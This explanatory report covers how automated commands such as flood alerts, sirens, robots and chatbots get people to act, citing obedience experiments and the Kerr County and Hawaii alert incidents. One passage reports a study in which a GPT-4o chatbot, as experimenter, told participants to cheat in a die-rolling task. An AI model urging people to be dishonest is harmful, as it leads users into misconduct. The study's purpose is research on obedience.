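# Automated commands that override people and machines, and the safeguards on them

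## What gives an automated message the power to command?

An automated command is a message that a machine produces or relays, that tells a person or another machine to act, and that the recipient normally acts on without deliberating. Emergency alerts on mobile phones are the most familiar kind. Cockpit systems also tell airline crews to climb or descend, government computers calculate debts and send demands for payment, and AI agents (language models that use tools to pursue a task) take instructions from one another. People and machines mostly obey such messages, usually with good reason, because the messages arrive quickly and tend to be correct. Obeying becomes a problem when a command is false, meaning that it was forged or sent without authority, or that it is factually wrong.

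A flood warning from Texas has all the parts that give an automated message the power to command. At 3:00 a.m. on 16 July 2026, the Austin/San Antonio office of the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, issued a warning for central Kerr County. According to the agency's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026), three to six inches of rain had already fallen and two to four more would fall each hour. The office declared a flash flood emergency for the towns of Hunt and Kerrville, gave coordinates for the area at risk and an expiry time of 9 a.m., and told people to seek higher ground at once. A line at the top of the warning requested activation of the system that broadcasts warnings over radio and television.

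The forecast office was the originator, meaning the person, body or program that starts a command. Its warnings pass through a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs to phones, broadcasters and weather radio. The gateway authenticates the message, but FEMA does not review or approve what the Weather Service has written, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). That review examined the flood that killed at least 135 people in the same region a year earlier. Phones in the affected area receive the alert automatically, unless the owner has opted out, switched to airplane mode or lost the network. This route is an override channel, meaning one through which a command can displace what the recipient was doing or had decided to do, such as sleeping.

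The recipient is the person or system that the originator expects to act. Rosalinda Torres, 65, who lives beside Town Creek in Kerrville, told Texas Public Radio (*Floodwaters reached higher ground in Kerrville this year*, 2026) that she saw flash flood warnings on her phone that night and stayed up. She did not specify which warnings. Every hour she went out with a flashlight to check the creek. At about 3:30 she opened the door and found brown water. She shouted for her neighbours, picked up her dog and drove with them to a supermarket.

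An independent check tests a command without relying on the same data, credentials or person as the command itself. Torres made one with her flashlight, which did not depend on radar or the forecast office. The check also took time, and she left only when the water had reached the house. A phone call had woken Alma Maldonado on the same street, but she fell into the current while trying to escape and went under.

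A forecaster started that chain, and machines relayed the message. Other commands that night were fully automatic. At about 3:30 a.m. rising water tripped sensors near campsites at Ingram and set off six private sirens, according to CBS News' *Did the newly installed flood sirens in the Texas Hill Country work?* Kerr County's emergency manager, by contrast, had said that he would decide when to sound the county's own new sirens, using forecasts and gauge readings, as Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026) reports. Three of the county's six sirens sounded on 16 July; the other three were in areas where KSAT's *How new flood sirens and warning upgrades helped Kerr County* (2026) reports only minor flooding. A camper in a tent may be unable to tell whether an official sounded a siren or rising water triggered it.

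### Four degrees of force

Commands differ in what happens if the recipient does nothing. The weakest command is advice. Under the section of Texas law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Movement of People* (2026), the governor may "recommend" that people evacuate a threatened area, and a resident who stays breaks no rule. A flood watch is weaker than advice because it only announces that conditions favour flooding.

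The next kind of message is an instruction that the recipient may refuse. "Seek higher ground now" is worded as an order, but the Weather Service can't penalize people who ignore it. In the town of Comfort, downstream of Kerrville, the volunteer fire department sounded its sirens twice, about an hour apart, because people were lingering. "Some people just don't want to leave," the assistant fire chief said in an Associated Press report published by WTOP News as *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026).

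An instruction backed by duty or penalty differs in law from one that people may refuse, even when the wording on a phone is much the same. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3111* empowers a mayor or a county judge, the county's chief executive in Texas, to order an evacuation. The state code, as published by FindLaw, lets those officials compel people to leave and authorise reasonable force to remove them. Someone who knowingly ignores a mandatory order and behaves unreasonably may also have to pay for their own rescue. *How Thursday unfolded*, by the Kerr County journalist Louis Amestoy, records that at around 5 a.m. the city of Kerrville ordered residents to shelter in place and then ordered the Quinlan Creek area to evacuate. A household there could have received a refusable instruction at 3 a.m. and an official order at 5 a.m. on the same phone.

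Direct actuation, the strongest degree, needs nobody's consent. The Maeslant Barrier, a pair of storm surge gates near Rotterdam, closes automatically when the water level is predicted to exceed three metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that operates it, keeps a team on hand when it expects flooding, but in principle the closure requires no human intervention, so a mistaken prediction of high water would also shut the waterway.

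The same message can be a command to one recipient and optional for another. The Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025) describes the alert that a US president, or someone the president designates, could send to the whole country. Broadcasters are legally required to carry it, and their equipment can download the message and insert it into the programme without any action by the presenter. Listeners at home are free to ignore it. No government has yet sent such an alert outside a test.

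### Four sources of authority

Penalties explain little of this obedience, since neither Torres nor most of the people who left that night faced any. An automated command gets its authority from some mixture of law, control of the machinery, a trusted credential or signal, and habit.

Law is the easiest source of this power to trace. The Weather Service has a statutory role in national preparedness, county judges have evacuation powers, and the president's power to send national alerts rests on the Communications Act of 1934, which sets almost no conditions on its use. But legal powers don't ensure that anyone is awake to use them. Kerr County had its powers throughout the July 2025 flood, yet the county judge was out of town and the sheriff and the emergency management coordinator were asleep when the crisis began, as they told legislators at a hearing covered in KSAT's *Flood timeline*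 (2025).

Control of the machinery can matter more than legal standing. At 3:33 a.m. on the night of the 2025 flood, the Weather Service issued a river flood warning for Kerrville. It had the same legal standing as the warnings that were setting off phones, and it came from the same office. But the distribution system does not pass river flood warnings to phones, the broadcast alert system or weather radio, so this one did not override any devices. The first phone warning to cover Kerrville went out at 5:34, and the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General says it gave about 26 minutes' notice, against a target of 65. River Sentry, the company behind the private sirens at Ingram, holds no public office, yet it can rouse a campsite because it installed the sensors and the sirens. The Congressional Research Service mentions break-ins to state and local alert systems, and those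 intruders had the same kind of power with no right to it.

The recipient of an automated command rarely sees the statute or equipment behind it, only a credential or a signal. A machine may receive a cryptographic key, while a person sees an agency's name on a screen or hears a distinctive tone or a siren. A signal commands only those who know what it means. Miriam Hernandez, who lives a few doors from Torres, heard sirens during the 2025 flood, assumed there had been a car accident, and kept sleeping. Two weeks before the 2026 flood, Texas Public Radio was still trying to find out from county officials what people should do when they heard the new sirens.

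Habit, which takes longer to form, also affects whether people obey a message. Without much thought, they obey a channel that has usually been right and ignore one that has often been wrong. Avantika Gori, a flood-risk researcher at Rice University, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that people in the area often receive flood watches with no flood afterwards, and can come to treat the next one as routine. *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* (Martinez, Foxhall and Ashby, 2026) reports that some people who received alerts in 2025 were not worried, because floods there are common. A year later, one resident felt her neighbours were taking alerts more seriously.

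That last observation is one person's impression, and it complicates the idea that reliability earns obedience. Weather officials said they had approached their warnings the same way in both years. The change the resident noticed came from a disaster fresh in everyone's memory. Legal powers, equipment and credentials can be in place before an emergency, but the originator only partly controls what recipients have learned to expect.

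### Genuine, authorised and correct

A command may have all four kinds of authority behind it and still be wrong. Authentication establishes who sent the command and that nobody altered it on the way. Authorisation establishes that this sender may give this command to these recipients now. Neither establishes that the command is valid, meaning right on the facts.

Three invented cases, set on the night in Kerrville, show how authentication, authorisation and validity can each fail. Suppose a prankster copies the layout of a Weather Service bulletin and texts the residents of Town Creek to gather in a riverside car park. Authentication fails because the message did not come from the Weather Service. Now suppose a dispatcher in neighbouring Bandera County logs in with her own account and orders Kerrville to evacuate. Her identity is certain and the creek may well be rising, but authorisation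 fails because she has no power over Kerrville. Finally, suppose a river gauge jams at thirty feet, and an authorised forecaster, using the correct account, orders everyone in Hunt to evacuate when the river is at its normal level. Authentication and authorisation both succeed, but the command is invalid because the gauge reading behind it is false.

A digital signature, a cryptographic proof of origin, would expose the prankster but not the dispatcher or the jammed gauge. A list of who may alert which county would stop the dispatcher. Only evidence about the river from a source other than the gauge would reveal the gauge's fault, because a second computer reading the same gauge would get the same false reading. This is a practical worry in Kerr County, where Texas Public Radio counted only nine gauges on the Guadalupe in the summer of 2026, with just one on each of its two headwater forks.

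FEMA does not intervene in the content of weather warnings, so the forecast office is responsible for their validity. In 2025 the office had no gauge upstream of Hunt on the river's South Fork, and staff telephoned the county for an eyewitness account as an independent check. The call logs in the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's review list a failed attempt to reach the emergency coordinator at 3:39 a.m. and three failed attempts to reach the sheriff's office between 3:40 and 3:43. At 4:03 the forecasters stopped waiting and declared a flash flood emergency based on radar and rain gauges. The 2026 bulletin, by contrast, names local emergency management as its source and marks the flooding as observed, which means someone on the ground had confirmed it before the command to move went out.

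### Two opposite errors

If the forecasters in 2025 had insisted on reaching the county first, their emergency declaration would have come even later. A safeguard against false commands, which move people who should have stayed where they were, can easily lead to more missed or late commands, which leave people in place when they should have moved. Safeguards against missed or late commands can just as easily lead to more false ones.

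Officials can be right to issue a flood warning even when a flood is unlikely. Let *p* be the probability of a flood, *F* the harm from a needless evacuation and *M* the harm from failing to warn of a real flood. Warning is worthwhile when the expected harm from not warning, *pM*, exceeds the expected harm from a false alarm, (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed flood is 99 times as bad as a needless evacuation, officials should warn whenever the chance of a flood is above one per cent. Warnings sent at exactly that threshold will be needless 99 times in 100, even if no one has made a mistake. Raising the threshold would prevent some of these false alarms but leave some floods without a warning.

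The formula leaves out how people get used to warnings. If Gori is right about alert fatigue, each needless warning weakens the next one, and *F* is larger than the harm of one lost night's sleep. Officials in Kerr County reasoned similarly in 2025. They sent no wireless alerts and said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf". CBS News counted 22 Weather Service warnings for the area.

An approval step can have the same effect as a high threshold. At 4:22 a.m. that night, a firefighter at Hunt asked the county dispatcher to alert residents through CodeRED, a local notification service. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. The rule is a sensible guard against a mistaken or unauthorised evacuation. The sheriff later told legislators that the alert went out at 5:01, 39 minutes after the request, but KSAT found no record of one before 5:34, which would make the delay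 72 minutes. The river at Hunt crested at 5:10, at more than 37 feet. It is unclear from the public record how much of the delay was due to the approval step and how much to confusion, but the firefighter's request was correct, so the check did not improve its accuracy.

Efforts to avoid missed warnings lead to more alerts. The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not reach phones, so the Austin/San Antonio office had decided to label all of its flash flood warnings with one of the two higher grades. This made the grades less informative. In July 2026 the Weather Service sent 38 alerts to communities in southwest Texas in a little over two days, and Kerr County and Kerrville added five of their own. One Kerrville resident, who received warnings about every two hours one night, told the Associated Press that she would rather err on the side of too much. Kat Sprawls, in Batesville, had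 her phone on do-not-disturb, and a friend had to call five or six times to wake her and tell her that the water was coming.

The 2025 and 2026 storms were too different for the two confirmed deaths that Martinez and colleagues report for 2026 to prove that more warnings are better. In 2025, most of the rain fell at night, within about three hours, on a small area at the head of the river. The 2026 rain came in several rounds over days and across a wide region, which gave people more time to notice.

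An independent check is one of the few measures that can reduce both false alarms and missed warnings, because it adds new evidence, whereas raising or lowering the threshold only trades one error for the other. But a check takes time, and the river at Hunt rose from ten feet to its crest in roughly two hours. Sirens triggered by rising water avoid the delay by skipping the check, so they depend entirely on the sensor and the siren working. In July 2026 they mostly worked, though one siren in the area failed to sound when first triggered, according to the governor, and went off on a second attempt five or ten minutes later.

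## Do people obey orders from a machine?

In a flood, it is hard to tell how much a warning makes people leave, because the rising water also drives them out. Rosalinda Torres had alerts on her phone in Kerrville, but she left when the creek reached her house. Experimenters can separate the two influences by having a machine give an order that little else in the situation supports. Many also compare the result with a group that gets the same order from a person. Most of these experiments use robots. In most of the experiments, roughly half or more of the participants obeyed the machine, and when the task was dull, they obeyed a human more.

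Many of the study designs are based on experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, and used a fixed series of prompts to urge them on if they hesitated. The volunteers did not know that the shocks were fake and that the victim was in on the deception. In the best-known version, about 65 per cent of them went all the way to 450 volts, as *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* recounts.

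### Dull work under a robot's supervision

Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's full procedure, so several teams have used tedious tasks instead of shocks. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) had people at the University of Manitoba rename computer files. They took orders from either a person in a lab coat or "Jim", a small, childlike humanoid Nao robot. A hidden operator in the next room controlled the robot's speech and gestures. The researchers told participants twice that they could stop whenever they liked. Whenever a participant objected, the human or the robot urged them to continue, and the session ended after 80 minutes or at the fifth objection. According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, 46 per cent of participants commanded by the robot kept renaming files for the full 80 minutes, even after indicating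 that they wanted to quit, and 86 per cent obeyed the human.

A follow-up study, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), compared robots with different bodies, and a robot that seemed to act on its own with one under remote control. About half the participants continued under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect. The researchers suggest that obedience may depend more on whether people see the robot as being in a position of authority.

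In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) measured how long people kept practising a task when a coach urged them to continue. Participants looked for hostile vehicles in grainy radar images, and the coach, called Alex, told them how many they had found. They were to practise until they felt ready for a test. The first four times a participant asked to move on, Alex urged more practice, the fourth time saying it was "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended the session, and there was no test.

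The first experiment used 60 civilians, ten in each of six groups. The coach was a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner), either in the room or on live video. After first asking to stop, people continued for an average of 21.5 minutes under the woman, 9.6 under the Nao and 9.8 under the Roomba. They seemed to continue slightly longer with the coach in the room, averaging 15.6 minutes across all coaches compared with 11.7 on video, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The second experiment used 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The cadets continued for an average of 27.6 minutes under a human coach and between 7.8 and 11.4 minutes under the robots. Baxter did no better than the Roomba, and the cadets, who were trained to follow a chain of command, obeyed the robots for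 about as long as the civilians did.

Haring and colleagues had no group that practised without a coach, so some of those ten minutes or so may reflect participants' own wish to do well on the test rather than the robot's influence. The experiments do show a large gap between the human and the robots in both samples. Participants found targets about as accurately under every coach, so they did not respond to the robots by working carelessly.

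Effort did fall in a more recent study. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) again used computer files, this time with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Participants changed file extensions, and if they paused for more than ten seconds, the robot or human supervisor could encourage them verbally. Obedience was 63 per cent under the robot and 75 per cent under the human. According to SWPS University in Poland, where the experiment took place, people under the robot averaged 82 seconds a file and completed 224 files, against 23 seconds and 355 files under the human. Those averages are difficult to reconcile, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours and 355 files at 23 seconds a little over two. A few very slow workers could have raised the average time, but both measures indicate slower work under the robot.

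The gap of 12 percentage points in obedience is uncertain because the experiments were small. An experiment needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 63 and 75 per cent, and the largest group in either of Haring and colleagues' experiments was 27. Small experiments can miss a real difference of this size or, by chance, show a much larger one, which may be partly why the Manitoba gap was 40 points. The teams' agreement on the overall pattern is more convincing than any of their percentages. In experiments in Canada, the United States and Poland, people doing tedious work obeyed a human more than a robot, but a substantial share still obeyed the robot.

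### Orders to hurt someone

That pattern disappeared when a robot ordered people to give electric shocks. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, tested 40 people, half instructed by a robot and half by a professor. Participants believed they were shocking a learner in the next room, who was an actor. This version of the procedure stops at the tenth switch, labelled 150 volts, to limit distress. In each group, 18 of the 20 participants pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the professor did so at switches seven and nine, and the two who refused the robot both did so at switch eight, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

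The experiment doesn't show that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in obedience runs from about 21 points higher for the robot to 21 points lower, so the experiment could have missed a considerable weakness in the robot's authority. The procedure also leaves little room for differences to appear. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) ran a similar test without a robot, and 36 of 40 people in the standard condition pressed every switch, again 90 per cent. If nearly everyone goes to 150 volts for any experimenter, a comparison that stops there can't show which experimenter has more authority.

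Larger samples do show a difference. In four experiments with 1,701 people, employees followed unethical instructions more readily when they came from a human supervisor than from an AI one. None of the experiments put people in a laboratory with a robot and a stranger apparently in pain, so they don't directly contradict the Polish result, but they make it unwise to generalise from 40 people to every kind of unethical order.

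Staging the harm also makes the results harder to interpret. The Polish participants may have thought that a university would not let them injure anyone, in which case pressing the switch shows trust in the university as well as obedience to the robot. Researchers try to screen out people who recognise the deception, and Haring and colleagues dropped five civilians who recognised Milgram's prompts, even though their experiment involved no shocks. But screening can't remove a general belief that laboratories are safe. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, avoids the problem by having volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's order, with no cover story. If a robot gave the orders in that design, participants who obeyed would know that the other person felt the shock. Until someone runs that experiment,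 the evidence supports only the narrower claim that most people will carry out a robot's apparently harmful order when they have reason to think that someone responsible is in control.

### A closed exit and a staged fire

Researchers in Australia tested whether people would obey a robot outside the laboratory, on two Sunday afternoons. They placed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of an exit from a public building. It told people who approached that the exit was closed and that they should use the other one, 30 metres away. The robot only partly blocked the way, so anyone could walk round it, press the door button and leave. Nobody had agreed beforehand to take part in a study.

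In the first version the robot spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78 per cent) went to the other door. In the second version it had no sign, but it spread its arms and rose to its full height if someone kept approaching. People found this more aggressive, and 29 of 48 (60 per cent) obeyed. The aggressive behaviour evidently did not help much, though if the two versions were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap that large close to one time in ten. The missing sign might also explain the drop. The researchers did not test a sign without a robot, or a human guard, so the results do not show how much the robot added to the effect of an ordinary notice. Obeying also required only a 30-metre walk.

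The stakes seemed much higher in an experiment at Georgia Tech. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that appeared to be on fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteer completed a questionnaire and read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

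All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had seen it blunder a few minutes earlier. "We absolutely didn't expect this," Robinette said in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers recruited 42 volunteers in all, most of them college students, and tested worse failures on some of them. Several saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. Participants began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Science in Poland's summary says "most people" accepted the directions to the dark room, which is a stronger claim than Georgia Tech's own account makes.

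The result of 26 people out of 26 supports only limited conclusions. The back exit was a believable way out, the robot's earlier mistakes concerned the way to a meeting room, and there was no human guide for comparison. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, describes the influence of three factors as speculative: people's prior attitudes to automation, the type of emergency and the robot's human likeness. The volunteers were also alone with the robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which people could follow either the robot or groups running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. A crowd gives people evidence that doesn't come from the robot, although it may be running the wrong way.

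### Legitimacy, competence and urgency

People may obey because they accept that whoever gives the orders is entitled to do so. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 conditions from Milgram's obedience experiments, with 740 participants, and found eight factors that influenced whether people went to the maximum shock. These included the experimenter's legitimacy, directiveness, consistency and distance from the participant. Across all these conditions, only 43.6 per cent of participants reached the maximum, while the famous figure of 65 per cent came from one particular arrangement.

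People may not readily accept a robot as a legitimate authority. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, gave 32 people difficult memory and attention tasks at the University of Toronto. Each participant answered, heard a suggestion from a Pepper robot, and could then change the answer. For half of them, Pepper ran the session alone as the researcher. For the other half, Saunderson ran it and introduced Pepper as a helper. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Pepper persuaded people about 60 per cent of the time as a helper, but as the researcher it persuaded only around 25 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. The robot was also more persuasive when it offered money for right answers than when it threatened to take money away for wrong ones.

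In the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Saunderson's explanation is that people find it hard to see a robot as a legitimate authority because they have no relationship or shared identity with it. He also suggests that some participants, particularly men, felt that the robot threatened their autonomy. Only 16 people dealt with the robot in charge, so the difference between the sexes rests on a handful of each, and this second idea needs a bigger test. The task also matters, because changing an answer on someone's advice depends on believing the adviser, while a person may well carry out an order from a boss whose advice they'd ignore.

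People also obey machines because they believe them to be competent, which is often a good reason. Alan Wagner, who worked on the Georgia Tech experiment, said that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. Doubts about competence may have made people less willing to obey Haring and colleagues' robots. Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback did little to help them learn the task. The human coach read from the same script, but people may have kept practising for her out of politeness. However, people who obeyed the robot at the Australian exit rated it only slightly more intelligent than people who walked past it did, and chance could easily account for the difference.

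People followed the robot even though it had just got lost, so confidence in its record can't explain their behavior. The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure. As evidence, they point to earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a simulation differs from a smoky corridor in more than urgency. A direct test would put the same robot in the same corridor, with and without smoke. If urgency does have this effect, it creates a problem for anyone designing warnings, because the people with the least time to check a command would also be the least inclined to check it.

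### Shifted responsibility and the awkwardness of refusing

Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls his account increasingly unconvincing. It is also unclear whether people can shift responsibility onto a robot, which nobody can blame or punish in the usual way. The closest evidence comes from people who give instructions to machines. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that people behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to an AI than when they did it themselves. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, attributes this to a "moral distance" between people and their actions. The same distance might arise when a machine gives the orders,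 but that is an extrapolation.

The robot results fit better with a simpler explanation, that people find it embarrassing to refuse someone to their face. A recent reinterpretation of Milgram's experiments divides the conditions by whether participants could stop without confronting the experimenter. An average of 11 per cent completed the shocks in conditions where they could, compared with 55 per cent where they could not. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, adds that no participant continued after the last of Milgram's prompts, the only one phrased as a direct order. On this reading, Milgram's volunteers were giving way to social pressure more than obeying commands.

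People seem to feel less pressure from a machine than from a person. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports a series of Chinese experiments in which employees were less inclined to follow advice to behave well when it came from an AI supervisor rather than a human one. The paper attributes this to employees worrying less about how an AI supervisor would judge them. AI supervisors therefore had less influence than human ones over good conduct as well as bad, which suggests that people care less about a machine's opinion of them and is harder to explain as a moral objection to taking orders from software.

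Embarrassment would also explain why people obeyed the human more than the robot in the experiments with tedious tasks, since the two used similar prompts but only the human could take offence. If so, the difference may be a poor guide to how people respond to automated commands sent as text. People aren't usually embarrassed to ignore a phone, so an emergency alert has to rely on legitimacy, a reputation for being right, and urgency.

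### Were participants obeying the researcher?

The main objection to all this work is that a robot in a laboratory has no authority of its own. Someone has put it there, and a participant who does as it asks may only be cooperating with that person. Some Manitoba participants seem to have thought so, since the researchers mention that people may transfer the authority from the robot to a human. In the follow-up, participants obeyed a remote-controlled robot about as much as one that seemed autonomous, as one would expect if they were responding to whoever was behind it. The Toronto result is also consistent with this objection, since Pepper persuaded more people when a human researcher introduced it than when it was on its own.

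Haring and colleagues' study addresses the objection most directly. The experimenter introduced the robot coach and left the room, and participants did not know that she was watching through a webcam. Some talked back to the robot in strong language. They still continued for about ten minutes after first asking to stop, so the researcher did not have to be in the room for them to keep going.

The experimenter delegated the same role to the woman in the human comparison group as to the robots, and all of them used the same script. If participants had been obeying only the absent experimenter, it should not have mattered who read the lines, but they continued for more than twice as long under the woman as under the robots. This shows that a human coach adds something to the experimenter's authority, but not that a robot does. The study had no group without a coach, so the robots may have added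 nothing, and participants might have practised for another ten minutes anyway.

The exit experiment comes closest to removing the researchers. Nobody had recruited or briefed the people who walked up to the robot, and the researcher monitoring it was out of sight. Most people still obeyed, but they may have assumed, as a sensible person probably would, that the building's managers had put the robot there.

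That assumption is not much of a flaw for studying automated commands in general. People also act on a flood alert because they believe the National Weather Service is behind it, and experiments with a robot that has a human sponsor reproduce that arrangement fairly well. They don't show whether people would obey a machine that they believed had nobody behind it.

### When a language model gives the orders

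Experiments with language models don't need a robot or a laboratory, and they can reach far more people. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI versus humans as authority figures*, recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The participants did a paid task under an arbitrary rule, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a fellow human. Only the attribution varied, so the comparison can isolate its effect, and the sample is large enough to detect a fairly small one. The experiment is less suited to answering the objection about researchers, because a participant who follows a pointless rule may be deferring to its supposed author or may simply assume that people in a paid study are expected to follow its rules.

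In one experiment, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about obedience to AI behaved more dishonestly. This correlation helps identify who is likely to follow a chatbot's bad instructions, but it doesn't show whether the same instructions would have had more influence coming from a person.

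Machines can also direct people's work by controlling their pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people or working AI managers scored participants' performance, and the scores determined their wages. The AI managers scored more harshly, so their workers earned 40 per cent less. These workers stayed motivated despite the lower pay, and their sense of fairness depended less on how far their score differed from their own assessment than it did under human managers. The workers were accepting a judgement rather than obeying an order, but the finding matters for automated decisions about money because people who don't feel unfairly treated have little reason to question whether the amount is correct.

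## How do false emergency alerts reach millions of people?

An emergency alert can reach a whole state within seconds. The networks that carry alerts don't check whether they are true, so how far a false alert spreads depends largely on where it enters the system. An intruder at a single radio transmitter reaches that station's listeners, while someone with access to a government account may be able to reach every phone in several cities.

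### From an official to a phone

In the United States, the president and thousands of federal, state, tribal, territorial and local bodies may send emergency alerts. *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters and phone networks, calls these bodies alerting authorities. An official at one of them writes the alert in specialised software, selects the area and chooses whether to send it to phones, to radio and television, or to both. The software submits the alert to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, the FEMA gateway that carried the flood warnings in Kerr County. According to the Congressional Research Service, credentials for sending alerts belong to an agency or jurisdiction rather than to individual officials. The gateway can therefore identify the agency that sent an alert, but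 it can't identify the employee from the credential alone.

Participating phone companies collect the alert from the gateway. Most use cell broadcast, in which a tower transmits one message to every compatible phone within range instead of sending a separate text to each number. The message can be up to 360 characters long. The company must cover the whole area the official selected and may overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, though looser rules apply to older equipment and to phones with location services switched off. Some companies also repeat an alert for people who enter the area later. T-Mobile told the FCC in 2021 that it had rebroadcast a test message six times at five-minute intervals on its newer networks. Repetition is useful when the warning is genuine, but a false one can also keep reaching new people until somebody cancels it.

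Radio, television, cable and satellite companies carry alerts through the Emergency Alert System, which has an older and a newer half. The older half relays alerts from station to station. For a national alert, FEMA contacts 77 radio stations directly, which together reach over 90 per cent of the population, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other stations monitor those 77, and more stations monitor those stations, in what engineers call a daisy chain. The alert travels as sound, with a burst of tones that encodes the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. A station's equipment retransmits the alert if the area is on a list that the station has programmed.

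In the newer half of the system, the same equipment downloads a digital version of the alert from FEMA's gateway over the internet. A station that receives the tones must wait at least ten seconds before relaying them, unless it finds the matching digital version sooner. If there is a digital version, the station must use it. The wait could in principle expose a forged tone, which would have no digital version at the gateway. But the FCC introduced the preference for digital alerts to improve sound quality, and a station that finds no match can still relay what it received.

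Phone owners can opt out of every kind of alert except the National Alert, which a president can send to the whole country. Phone companies join the system voluntarily, but those that join must transmit a National Alert immediately and ahead of any other. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018), then deputy chief of the FCC's public safety bureau, told a Senate committee that the system's design gives carriers and broadcasters no discretion to question whether an alert is false. The Hawaii alert had told everyone in the state that a missile was on its way.

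### Hawaii: a genuine alert about an imaginary missile

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL," according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. An employee on duty to send alerts at the state's emergency management agency had sent it through the agency's own account. The message passed both authentication and authorisation, so the gateway did not stop it.

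*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gave the FCC's first detailed account. Hawaii's emergency management agency had been practising for a missile attack, often without warning its staff, and the night-shift supervisor decided to run a surprise drill during the 8 a.m. shift change because it would be harder to respond then. The incoming supervisor heard about the plan but thought the drill was for the departing staff, and so was not in position to supervise. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used the script for a real attack, including the sentence "this is not a drill", which violated the agency's procedure.

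Three officers heard the recording on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the live missile alert from a drop-down menu that also contained test messages. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He clicked yes, and the alert went out at 8:07.

The employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, so at first they could not tell whether he had thought the missile was real or had meant to send a test and picked the wrong item. Wiley noted in the employee's favour that he correctly remembered the misleading sentence. The final report accepted his account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

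Whichever explanation is right, one person could send a missile alert to the whole state without anyone else's agreement. McGinnis told the senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only the officer at the terminal thought the attack was real. This is convincing for that morning, when the officer's colleagues had understood the recording. A second officer would have been less likely to help if the night supervisor had left out the word "exercise", since both officers would have relied on the same misleading phone call. Calling Pacific Command back would have been a more independent check, because the military already knew there was no missile.

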